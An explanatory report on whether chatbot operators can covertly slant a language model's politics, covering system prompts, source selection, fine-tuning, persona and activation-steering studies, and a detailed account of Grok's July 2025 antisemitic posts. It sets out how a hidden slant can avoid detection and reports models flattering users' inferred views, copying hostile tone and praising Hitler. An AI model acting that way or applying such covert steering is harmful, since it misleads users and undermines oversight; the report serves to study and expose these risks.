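# Can Operators Give Language Models a Covert Political Slant Without Open Extremism?

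## What operators control, and what counts as covert slant

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok run on such models. In *Position*, a paper on how methods for making models safe can also serve censors, Ball and Hackemann (2026) cite a survey of six countries in which the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Looking for information was the main use. Some of that information is political, and a chatbot's operator can slant it.

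The operator is the company or person that offers a model to users, sets its instructions and sometimes trains it further. The developer is the company that built the model. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a newspaper that builds a chatbot for its readers on OpenAI's model is only an operator. A slant is a consistent tilt of answers towards one political side, through the choice of facts or sources, emphasis, or framing. It is covert when the operator intends it and does not tell users, who are unlikely to notice it themselves.

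### Where a chatbot's answers come from

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first stage of building it, in which the developer trains it on an enormous body of text. Developers first filter the text to remove duplicates, personal data and junk, but filtering can also remove a historical event or a point of view. The model cannot later produce what the filter removed unless someone adds it in further training or supplies it in the conversation. Ball and Hackemann therefore rate pretraining as the deepest and most expensive point of control, available only to those who own the whole training process.

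An ordinary operator has no influence over pretraining, but a government may, even for models it does not own. Western models withhold some information when a user writes in Simplified Chinese. Their developers did not choose this tilt, which Ball and Hackemann trace to the Chinese state's influence over the text available in that language.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it again. In the most common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the main model towards answers the second model scores highly. Some developers replace much of the human comparison with a written list of principles. A developer can introduce a political slant into either method by picking like-minded raters or editing the principles. According to Ball and Hackemann,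 China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Operators can fine-tune a model when its developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service. This takes some money and skill, though far less than pretraining. The change persists in every later conversation until further training removes it.

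The easiest control to use is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation and that users usually do not see. Changing these instructions does not alter the model's weights, so an operator can rewrite or delete them in minutes. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI updated the system prompt of one of its models to make it more conversational, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, a study of how to audit chatbots for ideology, point out that even small changes to the prompt can alter the substance of answers as well as their tone. Ball and Hackemann call this kind of control superficial because it leaves the model's knowledge and tendencies alone. To a reader, though, a slant from a system prompt may look no different from one that took months of training.

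Many chatbots also search the web or a document collection before they answer. The operator decides which tools the model may use, and an operator that supplies its own search tool can decide which publications it covers. This can slant answers without any political instruction, because the model faithfully summarises what it retrieves from a collection that leaves out certain sources. Operators can also add a filter that blocks answers after the model has written them. Ball and Hackemann report that *Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping, which was then replaced by a refusal.

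An operator that is not the developer therefore controls the system prompt, the sources, any filter of its own and, where the developer allows it, fine-tuning. Users see very little of this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for model behaviour, notes that users typically see their own messages, the replies and sometimes the exchange with a tool such as search. They may not know that other instructions exist. If a chatbot links to its sources, users can see which ones it used but not which ones were unavailable to it. Kröger and Barkett add that a model's answers vary at random from one run to the next, so a user who gets an odd reply cannot easily tell a deliberate change from chance.

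### What the providers' rules allow

Operators that rent a model must accept the provider's terms. OpenAI last revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Under the new version, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers (OpenAI's word for operators) direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator, compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the ranking of instructions was fundamentally unchanged and that OpenAI had kept the same "red lines", the commitments it places above everything else.

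OpenAI allows users and operators to set a political viewpoint. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that they can explicitly steer tone, format and even point of view. Objectivity and truthfulness are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI's reason is that when a user asks outright for a different factual stance, the shift stays "transparent and legible". This reasoning holds when the user gives the instruction, but an operator gives it in a message the user never sees, which makes the shift legible only to the operator.

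One red line in OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits using the company's models, in any deployment, for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, a trade-press summary, gives a more concrete example from the February 2025 version: operators may give a chatbot a specialised role but may not have it pretend to be neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, also lists a rule in that version against facilitating targeted manipulation of political views. OpenAI's release notes describe four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026 without mentioning a change on political viewpoints, and Mowshowitz judged the October 2026 text similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, so both of these February 2025 prohibitions probably still stand.

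OpenAI permits an openly partisan chatbot and forbids one that falsely claims to be neutral. Between these cases, an operator might set a viewpoint without saying anything about neutrality, leaving users to assume the chatbot is neutral. OpenAI promises to be open about important rules in its own consumer products and never to use system messages there to compromise objectivity on purpose. It encourages other operators to follow the same principles but does not require them to.

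OpenAI justifies the wide latitude it gives operators partly by arguing that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users should lose them to competitors. Competition may work against a chatbot that refuses to discuss a subject, since users see the refusal, but it doesn't protect against a slant that nobody notices. Similarly, OpenAI can cut off an operator that breaks its policies only if it discovers the violation. A developer that runs its own chatbot, as xAI does with Grok, has no outside provider to police it, so only the law constrains it. Ball and Hackemann note that the European Union prohibits some manipulative uses of AI, whereas in the United States the First Amendment might to some extent protect a private company that manipulates its own system.

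Anthropic publishes a counterpart for its Claude models, the Claude Constitution. According to Mowshowitz, it emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action. Anthropic's approach presumably leaves more to the model's trained judgement when an operator asks for a political tilt.

### How extreme, and how hidden

People who worry about political chatbots often confuse how extreme the content is with how well the operator hides its intention. Explicit extremism means open hatred of a group, praise of those who persecuted it, or endorsement of political violence, and an operator can promote it openly. A covert slant can consist entirely of remarks that would seem ordinary in a newspaper.

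| | The operator declares its aim | The operator hides its aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate content** | A political party runs a chatbot under its own name, and the chatbot argues for the party's tax plan. | A company sells a "neutral" news assistant that regularly favours one party's tax plan. |
| **Extreme content** | A militant group runs a chatbot under its own name, and the chatbot defends violence against the group's opponents. | A company sells a "neutral" history tutor that makes excuses for a dictator who persecuted a minority. |

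Covert slant belongs in the top right. The case at the bottom right is harder to keep hidden because its content attracts attention. A parent who reads the history tutor's answer will start asking questions about the company, whatever the company declares. An operator that wants to stay hidden therefore has a practical reason to keep the content moderate.

However, operators do not always get the content they want. When xAI told Grok to be more "politically incorrect" in July 2025, the chatbot praised Hitler. The table sorts cases by what the operator discloses and what the chatbot produces, so an operator can end up in the bottom row by accident.

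Intention also separates covert slant from a model's ordinary lean. Kröger and Barkett cite studies in which models tended towards liberal views on social issues and often towards libertarian ones on economics. If no one intended that lean, it is a slant but not a covert one, however much it may influence readers. Ball and Hackemann doubt that any single model can be wholly neutral, since people disagree about what neutrality would look like. They use the word "misuse" only for violations of internationally recognised human rights and for control that serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decisions nor contest them. Covert slant fits the second description when the operator is powerful and has many users. A small operator with a fine-tuned model may have the same intention but much less reach, which is why Ball and Hackemann concentrate on the large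 developers.

### One question, four answers

Suppose an American user asks a chatbot whether the government should spend more to help poor tenants pay their rent. The chatbot could answer in any of these ways.

| Kind of answer | Slanted to the right | Slanted to the left |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | No slant: the cost of the programme, the number of families it houses and the main arguments on each side | The same answer |
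| **Selective facts** | Accurate figures on cost and fraud, and nothing on the families housed | Accurate figures on families housed and evictions avoided, and nothing on cost or fraud |
| **Coded language** | A remark that working people are tired of paying for "the inner city" | A remark that the objections come from "backward little towns" that cannot accept a changing country |
| **Open hostility** | Contempt for Black Americans, by name and as a group | Contempt for white rural Christians, by name and as a group |

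The selective answers contain no false statements. Readers can see their slant only by comparing them with the neutral answer, or by looking at many questions and finding that the omissions all favour the same side. The words in the coded answers refer to places, but many American readers will think of Black residents in one case and white conservative Christians in the other, and the operator can deny having meant either group. Open hostility is recognizable from a single answer, and the operator cannot plausibly deny it.

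Political scientists who study racial messages in election campaigns call the last two kinds of wording implicit and explicit appeals. An implicit appeal evokes attitudes toward a group without naming it in words. An explicit appeal names the group and openly expresses hostility toward it or a stereotype of it.

These terms describe wording, whereas "covert" describes what an operator intends and conceals. A party's official chatbot can make implicit appeals even when everyone knows whose chatbot it is. A covert slant can also work through selective facts alone, without appealing to any group. Research on campaign messages therefore applies directly to the coded answers, but only by analogy to those that rely on selective facts.

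Whether an operator can maintain a covert slant without open extremism depends on three things. The first is whether the steering works; Kröger and Barkett treat it as an open question whether anyone can reliably hold a model to a coherent ideological position. The second is whether the slant stays within the bounds the operator intended or spreads to other topics and turns into open hatred. The third is whether anyone notices, either the people who read the answers or outsiders who test them.

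## How a system prompt changes a model's political answers

A one-sentence system prompt can slant a model's answers to thousands of questions the prompt doesn't mention. The operator only has to indicate whose views to use, because the model already learned those views in pretraining from text by people of many political persuasions.

### From instruction to answer

The words likely to come next in a Republican campaign email differ from those in a Democratic one. A model pretrained on enough of both learns which opinions, words and sources tend to go together, and how to infer from a few words what kind of author it is imitating. Researchers use the word "persona" for the character that a model infers and then acts out, and a system prompt can set this persona directly.

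For every reply, the chatbot's software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the user's new question into a single text. The model converts each word of this text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them over many layers of calculation. At each layer, the numbers for later words depend partly on those for earlier words, so by the end of the question they also reflect the system prompt. The model then predicts a reply that fits both the system prompt and the question. An operator that asks for conservative views doesn't need to write separate rules for rent, taxes and immigration, because the model has already learned what conservatives tend to say about each.

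Political viewpoint can be measured in a model's activations, which are lists of numbers. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which a change of political perspective corresponds to movement in a roughly constant direction through this space. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) constructed such directions by subtracting the average activations for one class of examples from those for the opposing class. Researchers can then add a direction to the activations while the model writes and see whether its political answers change.

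### Partisan structure behind neutral answers

Developers usually train chatbots to give balanced answers on politics, and this training might have removed the partisan material that a prompt would select from. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examined this in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta with public weights. Meta released both a base version, which has only been pretrained, and a finished version, which was further trained to follow instructions and give preferred answers.

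Tam used a partisan direction from a companion paper, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026). The direction came from a simple classifier that learned to distinguish Republicans from Democrats using the finished model's activations on 190,491 tweets from members of Congress. At the eighteenth of the model's 32 layers, the classifier ranked a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time. The score for any text is the dot product s = h · ω, where h is the list of 4,096 activations and ω is the partisan direction.

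Tam had both versions complete 84 sentences on contested issues, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak. Scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253 for the base version and from −0.011 to 0.388 for the finished version. The base version continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the Foundation's own voice, and referred to the American Civil Liberties Union as "we" in another. The finished version described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions.

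Tam concludes that the later training disconnected the partisan structure from the model's writing without removing it. Two findings support this well. The classifier achieved its 93.5% on the finished version, so the difference between the parties was still detectable there. In the companion study, pushing the finished version's activations along the partisan direction made the model write partisan text, sometimes reversing its stance or inventing political authorities, though the push occasionally produced left-leaning text instead of the intended right-leaning text.

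Other parts of the argument are weaker. Tam used a second network to break the activations into 32,768 simpler patterns and identified five that matched recognisable party talking points. None of the five was active in the finished version on any of the 84 openings. Artificially adding two of them made the base version produce partisan text, but the finished version stayed balanced. Each addition shifted the partisan score by the same amount in both versions, and Tam takes this as a sign that the representation still responds. But this result was guaranteed, because the score is a dot product, and adding the same numbers to any activations changes it by the same amount. Tam also did not train a classifier on the base version, so it is hard to say how closely its partisan structure matches that of the finished one.

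Tam altered activations directly, which an operator writing a system prompt does not do. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) gave the same finished model a one-sentence system prompt asking it to respond as either a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. They recorded its activations for 9,493 common words and placed each word on 33 scales, such as good–bad and soft–hard. With no prompt, a word's place between liberal and conservative was unrelated to its place between good and bad (a correlation of 0.02). Under the liberal prompt, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" (0.75), while under the conservative prompt, words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good" (0.79).

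Seven other models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, changed in much the same way. Kozlowski and colleagues also trained simple word models separately on liberal and on conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between these word models resembled the changes the prompt produced, with an average correlation of 0.64. The sentence in the prompt therefore seems to temporarily produce some of the effects of training on one side's writing, without altering the weights.

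The changes were largely confined to politics. Kozlowski and colleagues built detectors that read from the activations whether the model treats a statement as true or an action as acceptable. On uncontroversial items, the detectors stayed accurate under both the liberal and conservative roles, apart from one truth detector that fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative role. On disputed moral questions, the readings changed with the role. Depending on the detector, the typical conservative stance had a 3–21% probability of being "acceptable" under the liberal role and 67–97% under the conservative one. A chatbot with a political slant can therefore remain right about films and geography, so its accuracy on those topics is not evidence that its politics are neutral. The prompt's effect had limits, though, as the model rarely denied climate change even in the conservative role.

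### Tone, position and performance

Prompts reliably change a model's tone and, in larger models, the positions it states. They have a small and uneven effect on how well it performs tasks, except those that involve politics.

A system prompt can change a model's political position separately from its tone. For *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), researchers tried several system prompts and read the results until OpenAI's GPT-4.1 voiced one party's views while staying concise and civil. Civility was apparently easier to get than disagreement. The instruction to disagree with participants had to be longer than the instruction to agree, because the model otherwise tended to accommodate them.

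Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, set ideology, style and tone independently, so that one far-right persona was aggressive and sarcastic while another was empathetic and analytical. Across 11,520 replies from four small models, the choice of persona mattered more than the choice of model. A version of one of the four models rated the replies, so human readers might have rated them differently.

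Researchers often measure a model's stated positions with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It scores economic views from left to right and social views from libertarian to authoritarian, each between −10 and +10. Most large models score on the libertarian left when they have no political instruction. The questionnaire forces a choice, whereas Tam's sentence openings let the model present both sides, which may explain why Tam found more balanced answers. The test is more than twenty years old, and its centre may not match the average opinion of any country today.

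Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the test to eight models in 14 languages, varying the wording and format 300 ways for each role. Google's Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized model, had an economic score of −2.73 with no role, +6.94 in a free-market role and −7.42 in a Marxist one, a difference of more than 14 points between the two roles. The smallest model's score hardly changed, probably because it was not responding to the content of the statements.

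Some combinations of economic and social views were harder to produce. In an authoritarian-left role, the seven larger models gave left-wing answers to 74% of the economic items but authoritarian answers to only 48% of the social ones, where random answers would score 50%. A search for refusals found them in about 0.04% of the relevant explanations, so the models were not refusing to answer.

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, found a similar unevenness when they added a political label to 200,000 short persona descriptions. In models with 70 billion weights or more, the label "right-authoritarian" moved the average by about 5 points on economics and 7 on social questions, while "left-libertarian" moved it by only 1 to 2 points on each. Three of the four smaller models shifted right on economics when given the "left-libertarian"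 label.

Commercial models' political answers also shift with the prompt. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six leading models survey questions and changed only who the questioner claimed to be. With no stated identity, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70–77% of the most partisan questions. This fell to 14–43% when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The models that leaned furthest left at the start moved furthest right, so the larger rightward shift may have more to do with how much room the models had to move than with any special readiness to follow right-wing cues. The cues appeared in the user's message and described the user, so the results are only indirect evidence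 about system prompts.

Real system prompts are longer than a one-line role, so a slant might get lost among the other instructions. Kröger and Barkett rewrote the published prompt of xAI's Grok 4 to favour a conservative Christian worldview while keeping its structure and tone. Their statistical test still detected a change in the answers.

The strength of a model's answers matters as much as their direction to an operator that wants to remain unnoticed. The largest Gemma model that Debevc and colleagues tested chose a "strongly" option on roughly 60% of statements when given no role, and on 79% to 94% in the four political roles. A centrist role cut the share to between 21% and 26%, but most answers still leaned libertarian left, almost as often as before. An instruction to be moderate can therefore soften a lean without removing it. That lean was the model's default, and Debevc and colleagues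 did not test whether such an instruction also softens a lean that the operator has introduced.

Agreeing strongly with policy statements is also different from judging people harshly. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), a model playing American partisans rarely gave extreme ratings such as "a lot more immoral", even though its answers separated the parties too neatly.

### When the job is to judge hate speech

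Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested whether a persona's politics affect how a model moderates content. Six open models took the Political Compass Test in the character of each of 200,000 synthetic personas. The persona descriptions mention things like jobs and interests, and the researchers added no political label, but the models' positions still varied widely. In Bernardelle and colleagues' version of this experiment, answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 covered 35% of the compass, and those from the 70-billion-parameter version covered 49%. An operator may therefore be able to shift a model's politics with a character description that never mentions politics.

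For each model, Civelli and colleagues then selected 400 personas with extreme scores and had the model judge, as each persona, whether posts and memes were hateful. Overall accuracy changed by at most 1.3 percentage points for the three text-only models. Two of the three models that also read images were similarly stable, but the third, a small model, lost 6.5 points. However, how often the models labeled content hateful depended on the persona. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 36.7% of texts with libertarian-left personas and 31.5% with authoritarian-right ones.

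The differences were larger when the abuse was political. The researchers used 688 Reddit posts that the original dataset labels as hateful, so every post the model did not flag counted as an error. The table shows the share that Llama 3.1 70B flagged.

| Target of the abuse | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| **Left-wingers** | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| **Democrats** | 64.9% | 49.0% |
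| **Right-wingers** | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| **Republicans** | 55.5% | 68.0% |

Left-wing and right-wing personas each caught more of the abuse aimed at their own side than the opposing personas did. The right-wing personas also treated the two sides more unequally. The comparison does not include the model without a persona, so it cannot show which group moved the model further from its default. In the smaller Llama model, however, left-wing personas flagged more abuse against every group.

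An operator could therefore run a moderation system that passes an ordinary accuracy test and still protects one party better than the other. Debevc and colleagues found that political roles had only modest effects on general hate-speech detection, which fits the small changes in overall accuracy here. When their models judged whether a debate topic expressed a positive or negative view of its subject, political roles lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 points on average, though the test used only 30 topics.

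### Raising the strength of the instruction

No published experiment appears to have raised the strength of a political instruction in steps and recorded when hateful output first appears. A few studies have compared weaker and stronger cues. Törnberg and Schimmel included weaker cues, in which the questioner claimed to work for a left-leaning or right-leaning think tank, and these shifted answers in the same way as open party membership, but by less. Debevc and colleagues compared short political labels with descriptions several sentences long. The longer descriptions made economic answers more extreme in larger models but made no difference in models below 8 billion parameters. Both results suggest that positions move further as the instruction gets stronger, but they don't show when a model starts to write slurs or praise dictators, because the models could only choose among survey answers.

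Olejnik let models write freely, with personas ranging from moderate to far left and far right. The models produced extreme content more often when answering a counter-argument than when replying to an original post. The instruction was the same in both cases, so an operator that tests a prompt only on opening questions may underestimate how extreme the model's replies will be in an argument. However, the study measured ideological intensity, and an intensely ideological reply isn't necessarily hateful.

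The finding closest to open extremism came when Debevc and colleagues used a wording that assigned no political role but discouraged models from challenging the statements put to them. This raised agreement with a claim of racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on a four-step scale, with increases in all 12 model variants. Agreement with a statement on astrology rose by nearly as much, so the models seem to have become more willing to accept whatever statement they were given. The researchers chose these examples afterwards because the changes were large, so the result is a lead for further tests. By contrast, one Gemma model in an authoritarian-left role rejected the racial claim by appealing to socialist equality. Making a model less likely to correct users may therefore produce extremist answers more readily than giving it a political side.

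Without a test that strengthens the instruction in steps, it is unknown whether hateful output increases gradually or appears suddenly, and whether it begins at the same strength for left and right slants. Operators therefore cannot look up how strong an instruction can safely be, and their own trials may miss rare failures. If a prompt leads to one hateful reply in 10,000, a trial of 300 questions has a 97% chance of finding none, but a chatbot that gives a million replies a day would produce about a hundred.

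## Grok's "politically incorrect" instruction and the posts of July 2025

The best-known failure of a political system prompt happened on the social network X, where users can get a reply from Grok by typing "@grok" in a post. Elon Musk owns both X and xAI, the company that develops Grok. Within one week in July 2025, Grok's answers moved moderately to the right on many policy questions, and for part of one day it publicly praised Hitler.

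### Earlier trouble with Grok's prompt

xAI had already reversed two political changes to the prompt that year. In February 2025, after Grok had named Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, users found an instruction in its prompt to ignore sources that accused the two men of spreading it. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee on its staff and removed the line. Grok's answers on the subject nevertheless stayed softer than before, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*. That month Grok also told users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, which xAI's engineering chief called a "really terrible and bad failure", as Fortune (2025) reported.

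In May, Grok began bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation. It then started publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, which let outsiders date many, but not all, of its later changes.

### From a new instruction to praise for Hitler

In June, a user complained that Grok was too progressive because it had written that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. By 6 July the published prompt had new instructions for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect"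 claims if it could substantiate them well.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated the code that prepares instructions for the bot on X. According to the company's technical account, reproduced on a Dutch page called *Groks instructies*, the trouble began with this update, which accidentally added old instructions that xAI had meant to retire.

Grok's posts about Jews on 8 July were openly extremist. It praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and treated a Jewish surname as a sign of hatred towards white people. PolitiFact quotes a post in which Grok recommended camps "and worse" on the grounds that half-measures fail. Grok also insulted the Polish prime minister in obscene Polish, and a Turkish court ordered a block on the chatbot after it insulted President Erdoğan.

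xAI switched off the bot's replies at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, about 16 hours after the update. Late that day it deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt, as *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* reported. On Saturday, 12 July, xAI apologised for "the horrific behavior that many experienced" and blamed the update, according to Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*.

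### When xAI removed and restored the phrase

Accounts of what happened to the phrase next seem to conflict. According to The Decoder's summary of reporting by *The New York Times*, xAI restored a prompt containing the phrase on 15 July. But *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a copy of a Grok prompt, already contains it.

Both can be right, because xAI kept separate prompts for Grok 3, the model behind the posts, and Grok 4, released on the evening of 9 July. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) noted on 11 July that Grok 4's prompt allowed politically incorrect statements, even though xAI had just removed that permission from Grok 3's. The return on 15 July therefore probably concerns the bot on X. This gives the following sequence.

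| Date in 2025 | Prompt for the bot on X | Prompt for Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **6 July** | xAI has added the phrase | Not yet released |
| **8 July** | xAI deletes the phrase | Not yet released |
| **11 July** | xAI adds an instruction not to trust mainstream media blindly | Contains the phrase |
| **13 July** | No reported change | Contains the phrase and asks for "empirical evidence" |
| **15 July** | xAI restores a prompt with the phrase | Still contains the phrase; xAI adds a line on independent analysis |

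On this reading, xAI never removed the "politically incorrect" phrase from its newest model. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* also found it in the published prompt after the mid-July changes. xAI evidently did not think the phrase was too dangerous to use.

xAI added other safeguards instead. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, Grok 4 could ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective question, and its prompt now called for empirical evidence "rather than anecdotal claims". The version of the prompt that Kröger and Barkett reprinted also instructed Grok to reject any of its own vulgar posts that it found while searching X.

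### What caused the posts

The published "politically incorrect" phrase was the first suspected cause. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, guessed on 10 July that this phrase and the line about media bias had caused the problem. Grok's answers had certainly changed. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, published on the morning of 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) connected users' complaints with the line about the media.

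TechCrunch's *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* quotes an exchange that went further. A user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and put subversive themes into films. Grok replied that Jewish executives dominated the major studios and that critics thought this influenced the content. The article was about the "improved" Grok that Musk had announced on 4 July, so the exchange probably came before the late-night update of 7 July. If so, the published lines may already have been enough for Grok to repeat an antisemitic stereotype in response to a leading question.

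Praise for Hitler goes far beyond being "politically incorrect", and the phrase doesn't explain it well. The phrase had been in the prompt since about 6 July, but the flood of hateful posts came on 8 July. Grok 4 then ran with a similar phrase without any reported outbreak on the same scale. Grok 4 was a different model with extra safeguards, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the phrase alone was not enough to cause the posts.

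xAI blamed the old instructions that its update had reactivated. Its engineers ran ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the fault disappears. They identified three lines. One said that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third asked it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Willison (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation of their effect: Grok put engaging the user above its "core values" and reinforced whatever leanings it found in the thread, including hate speech.

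The same instructions also described Grok as committed to "truth-seeking and neutrality", but this evidently gave little protection. Another line called Grok "maximally based", internet slang for someone who voices unpopular opinions without caring who objects. Such lines may have suggested the persona of an online provocateur, although xAI did not name the "maximally based" line among the causes.

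The timing fits xAI's explanation, as the posts appeared within hours of the update. The fact that they stopped is weaker evidence, because xAI switched off the bot rather than deleting the three lines. xAI says it later simulated the threads that had triggered the posts and confirmed the problem was solved, but nobody outside the company can check this. Willison found that the wording about political correctness that xAI blamed had never appeared in its published prompts. xAI also had a reason to blame forgotten code rather than the change Musk had just advertised.

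Even if xAI is right, permission to be politically incorrect may still have contributed to the posts, because one of the three lines it blamed gave Grok much the same permission as the published phrase, in blunter words. But the published phrase included a requirement to substantiate claims, while the old instructions combined permission to offend with a request to match the user's tone.

eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* mentions a further explanation, a rogue employee. That resembles what xAI said about the February and May incidents, and its account of July contains no such claim.

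### Copying the user's tone

There is independent evidence that Grok copies the people it talks to. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 public conversations involving Grok, containing about 1.1 million posts, from March to early October 2025. An automatic detector flagged 366 of Grok's replies as toxic, and three people then read each one to see what had led to it.

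Two patterns stood out. In one, the user asked Grok to play a character, for example to translate a post about floods in Nepal with swear words and in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg. In the other, Grok picked up the user's language without being asked to. For example, a user who had asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water swore at Grok with a slur, and Grok answered with profanities while correctly explaining how heat affects muscle proteins. These replies show that Grok could match a user's hostile tone, which is different from adopting a user's view of Jews.

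The dataset cannot establish what happened on 8 July. The flagged replies made up 0.09% of the total, and the detector classed none of them as a threat or an attack on a group's identity, even though the collection period includes the day Grok praised Hitler. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have deleted the worst posts before they could collect them. They also sampled less in July, at about 150 conversations every six hours, or roughly 400 over the 16 hours in question. The 0.09% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an incident like this produces hate.

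### Hostile users or a badly trained model

Musk gave another explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. Some users did set out to provoke it, and xAI gave "increased abusive usage" as its reason for switching the bot off. Hostile users help explain which posts Grok wrote and why there were more of them as word spread, but not why the posts began on 8 July, since X had plenty of provocateurs the week before. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* also reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

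People seldom use Grok for abuse in normal times. *Asking Grok* (2026) analyzed 169,137 prompts and replies on X and classed only 0.4% of the prompts as harassment, while more than half asked for fact-checking or context. However, 79.8% of the prompts were replies in threads, so an instruction to match a thread's tone could expose Grok to extremist language even when the user who prompted it had written nothing offensive.

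The remaining explanation is that xAI had trained a model that was unusually easy to push into hate. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that other models "can't be pushed into racism" by a small change to a system prompt. On this view, the prompt only revealed an existing weakness. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records that Musk had publicly asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, which he described as politically incorrect but true. It is not publicly known whether xAI used the replies, or in which model. In July 2025 the company had not published a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training and safety tests.

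xAI says the fault was independent of the underlying model and that no other service using a Grok model was affected. That is good evidence that the update set off the posts. It is weak evidence about training, because the other services did not receive the reactivated instructions, so a vulnerable model would have behaved normally there too.

Researchers could test Bicking's claim about xAI's training by giving the same instructions and threads to Grok 3 and several other companies' models. If only Grok produced hate, Bicking would be right. No such experiment seems to have been published, and Bicking's statement about other models remains an assertion. On present evidence, the reactivated lines most likely triggered Grok's posts, extremist posts on X supplied the content, and the contribution of training is unknown.

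### The moderate shift in Grok's answers

Two months after the incident, *The New York Times* published a study of Grok's politics under the headline "How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image". The newspaper used xAI's API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It put each of xAI's past system prompts before the questions to recreate how Grok would have answered on different dates.

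According to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right by 11 July, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. A prompt that makes a model more conservative overall can evidently have the opposite effect on some subjects.

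The Decoder reports that the 16 May version of Grok declined to say, without neutral statistics, whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. In another case, Musk objected when Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and promised to "fix that by morning". Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that the new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns.

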